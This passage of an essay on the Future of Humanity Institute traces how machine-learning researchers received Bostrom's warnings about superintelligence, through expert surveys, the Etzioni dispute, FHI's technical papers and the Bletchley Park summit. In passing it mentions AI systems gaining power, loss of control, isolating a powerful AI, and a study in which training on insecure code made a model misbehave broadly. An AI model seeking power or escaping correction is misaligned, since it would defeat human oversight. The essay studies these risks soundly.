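Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that, for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's headline made the stronger claim that experts saw no threat. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

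Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. A danger can be serious and still be more than 25 years away, as with climate change. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of AI safety among the experts who saw nothing to fear.

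They also argued that the two surveys agreed. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample had given 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of merely human-level AI, and only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. People with those views would naturally tell Etzioni "more than 25 years".

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He did not withdraw his reading of the survey. In his view, he and his critics agreed that claims about risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

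Etzioni's data are good evidence that most of the fellows who responded thought superintelligence was distant. But the reply to Etzioni is clearly right that the data are not evidence that experts saw no threat.

But Dafoe and Russell overstated their own case too. They wrote that more than half of the top researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, without adding that "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. They called Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, which is true of the dates but doubtful for the fellows who answered "never". A quarter of Etzioni's respondents gave that answer, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said the chance of a human-level machine would never reach 50%. Both results may be right, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. But Dafoe and Russell passed over a sizeable minority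 of eminent researchers who rejected Bostrom's premise outright.

### The forecasts after ten years

When Etzioni's fellows answered "more than 25 years", they meant after March 2041, so it is too early to judge that answer. They were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, because in March 2026 no system was much smarter than the best people in practically every field.

However, most of the reasons for thinking it remote no longer hold. Etzioni had pointed out that AI programs could not score above 60% on eighth-grade science tests. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass one, and Inverse reported that no team passed even on the multiple-choice questions. In 2019, the institute's own program scored above 90% on such questions.

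Etzioni later proposed warning signs that general AI was close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, lists self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. He thought a machine passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. Chatbots have since passed versions of the full test in experiments, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.

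The definition Etzioni put to the fellows mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. Wisdom is harder to measure, and present systems still make mistakes that a sensible adult would not. But METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, which are mostly software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. If anything like that continues, 2041 is a very late date. The 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" may still be right, but they would have a hard time defending that answer now, and the 20 who said "never" would have a harder time.

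Bostrom was also too cautious about the pace of AI progress, writing that the experts he surveyed put too little weight on late dates for human-level AI. Specialists were slow to expect faster progress. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that AI researchers gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment processing site by 2028, but AI agents could do such work well before then.

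### Whether Bostrom understood the technology

Etzioni's article also contains two common objections to Bostrom as a messenger, that he speculated without data and that his institute stood to gain from finding threats. A third objection was that he and his colleagues lacked technical competence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave the most careful version.

Davis (2014), an AI specialist, praised the opening chapters of *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* as the best survey he had seen of how superhuman intelligence might arise. He thought Bostrom began making mistakes when he drew conclusions from this material.

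Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and writes equations for its growth. Davis argued that Bostrom's prediction of a rapid jump from human to superhuman ability depends on this simplification. A slower machine can do anything that one ten times faster can do, given ten times as long. More intelligence also doesn't always bring more power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant among mice.

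Davis also thought Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to teach a machine ethics. Bostrom had written that programmers would have to define moral terms all the way down to operations on a computer's memory. Davis replied that the same reasoning would make computer vision look hopeless, yet Bostrom assumed that AI would solve vision. Davis argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand their morals. Its makers could therefore choose some admirable people, now dead, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

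Davis was largely right about moral understanding. Language models picked up a good working knowledge of what people approve of from ordinary text, without anyone defining goodness in machine code. But a system can understand morality without acting on it, as a con artist does. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about a system's goals, whatever the system knows, and Davis's proposal works only if developers can make the machine adopt the instruction as its goal, which they still cannot do reliably.

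FHI's technical judgment looks worse on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software. The institute published a roadmap for it in 2008. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, 46% of the AGI group chose brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Brain emulation has contributed almost nothing to the leading systems of 2026. But the surveyed experts also underrated artificial neural networks, the basis of all those systems. Across all four groups, 40% chose neural networks, fewer than the 48% who chose cognitive science.

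People whose competence nobody doubts had also raised the alarm. Dafoe and Russell cite Alan Turing, as well as Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, who stated the problem in 1960. In a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, British and American computer scientists rated the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, lists prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, beginning with Russell. The blog's *Book Review* (2020) calls Russell's *Human Compatible* proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

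Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, shares Bostrom's worry. His agreement is a good defence of the argument but a weaker defence of Bostrom, because researchers who learn of it may read Russell instead.

### Speculation without data

Etzioni mocked Bostrom as the first "actuarial philosopher", a term he thought was almost a contradiction because assessing risk is statistical while philosophy deals in concepts. He wrote that Bostrom's book offered one aggregate of surveys in over 300 pages of "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors".

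Actuaries estimate risk from records of past losses, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Anyone who insists on them will reject every warning about a new technology until it has done harm. Dafoe and Russell compare Bostrom to nuclear engineers who study how a reactor might melt down. They also recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

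The Rutherford story is memorable but proves little, because one could answer it with a long list of inventions that never came. In the 1950s, AI's founders promised human-level machines within a few decades. Müller and Bostrom admit that forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when one asks. FHI and its critics disagreed less about the reliability of forecasts than their quarrel suggests. Sandberg writes that there is good reason to doubt experts' individual and combined forecasts, but that their attitudes may still be worth surveying.

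Etzioni's objection is stronger against numbers than against reasoning. Davis noticed that Bostrom, a committed Bayesian, gave no probability of disaster in the book. Ord later put the probability for AI at one in ten, and a critic could fairly ask where that number came from. But Bostrom's main claim is conditional: if people build a system far more capable than themselves without knowing how to control it, they may not be able to correct the mistake. A critic can test that reasoning by looking for a flawed step, as Davis did. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that few people did this. He wrote that people were "too quick to form an opinion" and that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work.

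### An interest in finding threats

Etzioni's anonymous fellow also wrote that the role of Bostrom's institute was "to find existential threats to humanity" and that Bostrom saw them everywhere. The remark was rude, but Goldman's novice would want to know who stands to gain from a claim, and FHI's income rose sharply after *Superintelligence*. An institute that studies existential risk will also tend to hire people who already think the risks are large, so its conclusions could be biased in that direction even if everyone there is sincere.

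AI researchers had opposing interests, since their salaries, grants and reputations depended on a technology that Bostrom was calling dangerous. Because both sides had something to gain, it makes more sense to look at what FHI published when the evidence was reassuring. Sandberg describes an early paper by Bostrom and Tegmark that put an upper limit on the probability of a class of speculative catastrophes. Ord and two colleagues did the same for human extinction from natural causes, and concluded that the natural risk was lower than the risk from people. The institute also published Eric Drexler's argument that powerful AI need not be an agent with goals of its own, contrary to a central assumption of *Superintelligence*.

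Two advocates of research on AI risk wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. Alarmists would also be expected to say the opposite, that disaster was close. The two wanted to start research early because they thought making such AI safe would take decades. Bostrom eventually worried about too much fear of AI as well as too little. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* reports his concern that a backlash could lead to technological stagnation.

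The institute's hiring was still biased. The natural-risk papers even helped FHI's case, because they made human-made dangers such as AI look worse by comparison. FHI's arguments are worth considering, but the fellow's complaint is a good reason to check them with particular care.

### The people who wanted to build general AI

Some AI researchers were on good terms with FHI well before Etzioni's article. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke, and circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees. In September 2013 Russell gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford. FHI invited both men, so their talks may show little more than that they were willing to come.

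An invitation in the other direction is better evidence of Bostrom's standing. Google, which had bought DeepMind in January 2014, had him speak about *Superintelligence* in its series of author talks and released the video that September (*Nick Bostrom*, 2014). Companies invite many authors, but Bostrom's book was about how their most ambitious research could end in catastrophe.

The main divide may have been between people who were trying to build general AI and everyone else. A researcher who thought general AI was impossible, or centuries away, could set Bostrom's book aside more easily than a company founded to build it could. Scientists who advise the Pentagon made a similar distinction in a 2017 report, which traced the fears about AI to one small area of research, general AI, according to Slashdot's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

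Müller and Bostrom's survey partly supports this. The AGI group gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors did. On average, its members also put 52% on an outcome that was either extremely good or extremely bad, compared with 28% among the most cited. Like Bostrom, they thought general AI would change everything, for better or worse.

But other evidence does not fit. The philosophy and theory group was often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, and few of its members did technical work, yet it gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18%. Russell was a university professor who expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. In the 2016 survey of conference authors, according to Slate Star Codex, most accepted that Russell's version of the argument described a real problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the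 time than other problems in AI.

Researchers' expectations of AI therefore seem to have mattered more than where they worked. The two are easy to confuse because people at companies such as DeepMind were more likely to expect general AI. Geoffrey Hinton was at Google when he took part in Etzioni's survey. He was one of 44 fellows who let Etzioni name them, though their individual answers stayed private. He resigned in 2023 and became "a public authority on A.I. threats", in the words of The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024). He told *The New York Times* when he resigned that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

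## The institute's attempts to work within machine learning

By the time Hinton changed his mind, FHI had spent roughly a decade trying to win over ML researchers. Sandberg writes that its members began to publish regularly at AI conferences because practitioners doubted the science behind AI safety, and because the members found the technical questions interesting. Publishing there was a way to earn credentials that ML researchers recognise, though Sandberg also lists credentials and mainstream acceptance among the things FHI gave little weight. That attitude was workable with most academics, but not with the people who would build the systems FHI was worried about.

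### From in-house reports to AI conferences

FHI took on Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. A few of the publications listed in Sandberg's history show that the work moved towards outlets that AI researchers read.

| Year | Subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Making a machine indifferent to certain facts | FHI's own series of reports |
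| 2012 | Keeping a powerful AI isolated from the world | *Minds and Machines*, a journal that publishes philosophy of AI |
| 2015 | Designing AI that accepts correction | A workshop at the AAAI conference |
| 2016 | Interrupting a learning system safely | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence |
| 2018 | A survey of ML researchers' forecasts | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
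| 2021 | Statements on the broader impact of AI research | *Nature Machine Intelligence* |

Bostrom was a co-author of the 2012 paper, but neither he nor Ord wrote any of the later ones.

Armstrong wrote the 2016 paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, a leading laboratory, and a technical conference accepted it. This was about as good a credential as FHI could get from a single paper. But it was a credential for Armstrong's work on a specific problem, and a reader could admire the paper and still think *Superintelligence* was speculation.

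Oxford's rules made it hard for FHI to build a longer record in machine learning. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. Osborne, the ML professor associated with FHI, held his post elsewhere in the university. FHI therefore relied on junior researchers, outside co-authors and, from 2018, scholarships for doctoral students in fields such as engineering and computer science. Few of the junior researchers and students had a reputation in ML when they arrived.

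### Asking the researchers

FHI probably reached more ML researchers with a questionnaire than with any technical paper. Sandberg says the institute "pioneered" systematic surveys of experts on the future of AI, though Michie had polled computer scientists in 1973, and another team ran a survey in 2009, two years before FHI's first. The institute's early surveys were small, and in the one by Müller and Bostrom, 42% of the answers came from people committed to building general AI.

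Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) avoided that problem in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by writing to everyone they could reach who had published at ICML or NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2015. Three of the five authors, Katja Grace, Dafoe and Evans, were at FHI. They developed the questions by interviewing ML researchers, kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered payment and did not reveal the subject in the invitation. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 replied.

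The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. If one person's curve gave an 80% chance by 2050 and another's gave 20%, the average would be 50%.

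The combined forecast was an even chance of such machines within 45 years. Opinions varied widely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected them in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who studied in North America. More senior and more cited researchers did not give noticeably different dates, which matters for the dispute with Etzioni because he argued a few months later for consulting more eminent people.

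Respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% to an extremely good one. Asked about research on minimising AI's risks, 48% said society should give it more priority and 12% said less.

Such survey results were useful to officials because an MP who could not judge a forecast about AI could still learn what the field thought, without having to take FHI's word for it. Cotton-Barratt told MPs on 24 May 2016 what earlier surveys had found, and the new survey was under way that month.

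ML researchers could use the results too. A researcher knows what a few colleagues think but can't easily find out what thousands of others think, and one who is privately worried may wrongly assume that hardly anyone else is. Grace and her co-authors offered that information without asking anyone to defer to a philosopher. Gates's talk may have done well in the reading test for the same reason.

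The survey appeared in a respected AI journal in 2018, and Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. That ranking measures attention, much of which may have come from journalists. Completing a short paid questionnaire is also weak evidence that a researcher respects whoever sent it.

### What changed after 2016

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two further rounds of the survey. The 2022 round went to authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added ICLR, two broader AI conferences and a journal, and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

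| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

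The 2016 figure for safety research is a point higher here than in the original paper. The figure rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about nine points between groups of that size.

A change of wording cannot explain the increase either. Zhang and colleagues also found 68% support in 2019, though they described safety research in less alarming terms than the 2016 survey had. The 2022 survey used the original examples again and got the same result. The increase was not a reaction to ChatGPT either, because the 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. Support rose by only two points in the following year, when AI risk became front-page news.

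ML researchers became much more favourable to safety research between 2016 and 2022, the years when FHI was most active among them. The institute may deserve some credit, but in the same period large laboratories hired safety teams, Russell published his book, and language models improved quickly. The surveys had no question about what had changed people's minds.

The surveys show that many respondents supported the research without accepting FHI's reasons for it. The 2023 survey listed 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave each trait at least an even chance except taking actions to gain power, which is close to the behaviour that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Just over half called Russell's version of the control problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally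 think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

In 2023, 55% of surveyed researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, while only 17% said that misunderstanding played little or no part. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant. Many respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but they could easily have believed that a philosopher who had never trained a model misunderstood the research too.

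The forecast date for machines that can do everything moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little over a year. People who specialise in AI may still be slow to expect progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting many kinds of events, expected this by 2028.

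AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Opinion has probably moved again since then. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys worded the question differently, so comparing them doesn't give an exact trend.

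### The wording and the missing answers

Critics of the survey series, including Dietterich and O'Donovan's team, objected to how it framed its questions. Its own results show that wording affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence existed said 17 years on average. Others were asked how likely it was to exist by certain fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

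The forecasts for tasks and jobs are even harder to reconcile. Respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people 69 years before they could do every job, even though jobs are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

The numbers for extinction vary less. The 2023 survey had four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. However, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which came from the 2019 survey of 524 conference authors, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a different survey in 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

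People are also bad at estimating small probabilities. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. ML researchers are better with numbers, but when they write "5%" they may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

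A larger worry is that about 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. If researchers who feared AI were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Few people can therefore have quit in protest when they reached the questions about extinction.

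Grace found the same 5% median probability of extinction or a similar disaster among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against the charge that committed safety advocates produced the result. But it also makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion, because people who have barely considered a question are mostly guessing, however much they know about neural networks.

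These checks cannot show what the majority who did not respond think. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, as Dietterich did, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who did not respond. The sample was also unbalanced in ways unrelated to fear of AI. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their underrepresentation made the field look less worried than it was.

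Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace answers that much of the money went to respondents, typically $50 each, to attract people who were not already interested. She also thinks the series compares well with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. She puts that survey's response rate at 4%, which is roughly the share of people emailed whose answers were analysed.

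The surveys are too crude to support a precise probability of extinction. Grace claims only that the answers of thousands of researchers disprove what people had often said, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk. This helped FHI, because its critics could no longer dismiss the worry as something only outsiders felt.

### Misuse and impact statements

FHI found more common ground with ML researchers when it wrote about harm that people might do with AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a workshop the institute had organised the year before. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt, whose essays later came first in the reading test. Joanna Bryson also co-authored it with Bostrom's staff, although she had no patience with his account of AI safety.

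The report advised researchers to consider how others might misuse their work and whether to assess the risks of some papers before publication. This went against the field's habit of openness. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, many researchers complained that the company was exaggerating the danger and making its work harder to check. Yet when Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors later that year, a majority supported some form of review for potential harm before publication.

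Researchers also had little resistance to the subject itself. In 2023, 73% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. A researcher can accept this without believing that a machine will ever have goals of its own, because the danger comes from people and a competent engineer can picture how it would happen.

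FHI researchers also joined a debate about the rules of ML conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS began to require statements on the broader impact of research. Dafoe, his colleague Markus Anderljung and four co-authors discussed such requirements in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Their article came too late to have prompted the rule. Authors can also satisfy such a rule by writing about privacy or bias, and many people with no interest in superintelligence wanted them to. Still, FHI's researchers were now advising ML researchers on how to run their field, in a journal that ML researchers read.

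### Who gained the standing

Most of the credit for this work went to the individual researchers rather than the institute, and they kept it when they left. Dafoe moved to DeepMind, Brundage moved to OpenAI, and Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the article on impact statements, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

Such departures were likely because FHI offered contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended about 30% of them. From 2020 the Philosophy Faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and in 2021 the governance team, the institute's largest, left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The survey series also moved away from FHI. The paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds lists no FHI affiliations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2016 and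 2022 rounds as run by AI Impacts in collaboration with others, but mentions only AI Impacts as running the 2023 round.

Some of this was intentional. Sandberg writes that FHI tried to find neglected subjects, show that researchers could make progress on them, and then hand them over to others. An institute with that aim should expect others to get much of the recognition. As a result, an ML researcher could come to respect work that began at FHI without thinking better of the institute.

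Bostrom and Ord probably gained least from these attempts. Neither co-wrote the Grace surveys, the paper with DeepMind, the report on malicious use or the article on impact statements. Sandberg calls the 2016 survey "much-cited" and the 2018 report "influential" but gives no citation counts, and even high counts would mainly reflect well on Grace, Brundage and their co-authors. The surveys covered researchers' views on risks, not on the philosophers who had warned of them, so they cannot show whether either man's reputation improved.

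Owain Evans's career is the best evidence that a doctorate in philosophy did not itself prevent someone from being heard in machine learning. He became known in the field for experiments on language models and went on to lead Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Other researchers could test this claim on their own models, and they soon repeated and extended the work. Nobody could have tested the argument of *Superintelligence* that way in 2014.

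## Whether access to government helped or hurt the philosophers among researchers

Evans got machine learning researchers to listen by running experiments that others could repeat. Bostrom and Ord owed more of their reputation to their books and to advising politicians and officials. ML researchers who learned of this advising might have thought better or worse of the two philosophers, wanted a share of whatever the government was offering, or paid no attention.

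| Possible effect | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Researchers take an invitation from government as a sign that the speaker is worth hearing | Conferences and laboratories take more interest in FHI after a prominent hearing or speech |
| Suspicion | Researchers start to see the speaker as a lobbyist | Complaints about FHI's motives grow along with its policy access |
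| Resources | Governments spend money on the problem, and researchers want the grants and jobs | ML researchers move into AI safety, whatever they think of philosophers |
| Indifference | Researchers do not notice or do not care | Opinions follow events in machine learning and ignore those in Westminster |

Several of these could be true at once, because policy affects researchers differently. A professor looking for public funding will not react to a hearing the same way as an engineer who wants to release a model freely. There seems to be no published survey of ML researchers on whether FHI's policy work changed their opinion of the institute, so the evidence is indirect.

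### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility, and most of the relevant experiments involve climate scientists. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The team published its results in 2017, and one member described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*.

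The post had six versions. In three, Wilson gave only information about a recent finding, the risks of climate change, or the pros and cons of different policies. In the others, he called for action in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations. Only the nuclear post reduced his credibility, according to the publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

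If ML researchers reacted as these readers did, FHI should have lost little by talking to Parliament. Cotton-Barratt had asked MPs to support research, and Bostrom had agreed with Wooldridge that a general law on AI would be a mistake. Such advice resembles Wilson's safer posts. Many ML researchers strongly oppose making governments license the most powerful models or stop companies from publishing them, so demanding either would be more like the nuclear post.

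Later experiments found somewhat more harm to scientists' credibility. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans two profiles of environmental scientists. One shared research through the media and public lectures, while the other went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, though no less persuasive. The typical difference was about 0.15 standard deviations. In a further experiment with 636 people, a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience was also judged less competent.

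Thürmer and colleagues distinguish activism from advocacy, in which scientists use their expertise to advise policymakers or the public through conventional channels. FHI's briefings and committee evidence were advocacy, so the institute had less to fear than the scientists in these profiles.

Open partisanship hurts researchers' credibility much more. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles reflected political views taken from real tweets. Respondents found strong Republicans 39% less credible than neutral academics, and strong Democrats 11% less. FHI dealt mostly with officials and cross-party committees, so it probably avoided this loss of credibility.

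Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who resemble ML researchers more closely than the general public does. On balance, they expected academics to gain a little reputation by giving opinions within their field and to lose a little by giving them outside it. A philosopher who explained AI to Parliament was arguably speaking outside his field, while Hinton would have been speaking within his.

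There are other reasons to doubt that findings about the public apply to ML researchers. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt one's ability to produce objective knowledge. Only colleagues can properly judge the research. Wilson's readers had to rely on a biography, and they were judging a climate scientist on the climate. ML researchers were judging an outsider on a subject they knew better than he did, and they would be subject to any rules that resulted.

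Academics' suspicion of colleagues who become public figures is known as the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* calls the suspicion unfair, because Sagan averaged a peer-reviewed article a month and academics who engage with the public tend to have better publication records than those who do not. This defence works poorly for Bostrom. Astronomers who doubted Sagan could look up his work in their own field, but an ML researcher who looked up Bostrom's work would have found a great deal of philosophy and very little machine learning.

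The experiments are good evidence that moderate advocacy does little harm to a scientist's standing with the American public, but they are weak evidence of how machine learning researchers regarded FHI.

### The argument over Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit was harder for most ML researchers to miss than a House of Lords hearing in 2017. The British government held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. According to the Institute for Government, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech shortly before the summit that there was no cause for alarm yet, but mentioned that a superintelligence might emerge and cause human extinction. That possibility had been the main warning of *Superintelligence* nine years earlier.

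The weekend before the summit, the ML researcher Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim* reports his reasoning that if frightened governments restricted open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, a few companies would end up controlling the technology. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

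LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since Meta was one of the largest companies releasing open models. He also wrote that the great majority of academic colleagues favoured open research and that very few believed in the "doomsday scenarios", according to a copy of the post in *Regulate Us!*, a forum discussion. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey of that October, in which half the respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 5% chance, though LeCun could fairly reply that someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance does not believe in it.

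Other people in the field objected to the subject itself. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said in June 2023 that spending all our time debating extinction was "absurd", as Mollman reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023). The same month, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) described many AI researchers and ethicists as frustrated. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race for it and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive and former UK deputy prime minister, compared the fears to an old "moral panic" about bicycles, as Hogg wrote in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (2023). His remark is evidence of Meta's position but not of researchers' views.

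A researcher could worry about large companies and still welcome government involvement. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) quotes Jakob Foerster, an ML researcher in its engineering department, who thought it "great that regulators are taking AI safety seriously". He also insisted that regulation must not increase the lead of a few private companies, and wanted far more public money for leading AI research and AI safety.

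Demis Hassabis of DeepMind denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: existing harms such as misinformation and bias, deliberate misuse, and longer-term loss of control over general AI. He wanted governments to begin work on the third before it became urgent. This answers the complaint that people like him cared only about extinction, but it does not settle the question of motive, because companies can sincerely want regulation that also favours them.

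Some critics found the summit's results better than they had feared. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London and had criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the final declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, observed that the declaration had extended "safety" to cover human rights and the UN's development goals. He hoped this meant that governments had recognised that a focus on existential risk was too narrow. Officials had taken up the philosophers' concern but reduced its prominence by adding others, which suggests that existential-risk advocates had not captured the summit.

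Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute still thought the summit was a step in the wrong direction. He complained that its organisers were ignoring a decade of research on ethics and regulation, which had produced remedies for known harms. Carissa Véliz, who belonged to the same Faculty of Philosophy as FHI, similarly said that serious researchers had worked on AI ethics for years and that agreeing that AI was risky was "no progress". In this dispute, the AI-risk philosophers' main rivals for the government's attention were other academics, many of them also outside machine learning.

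### Whom the critics blamed

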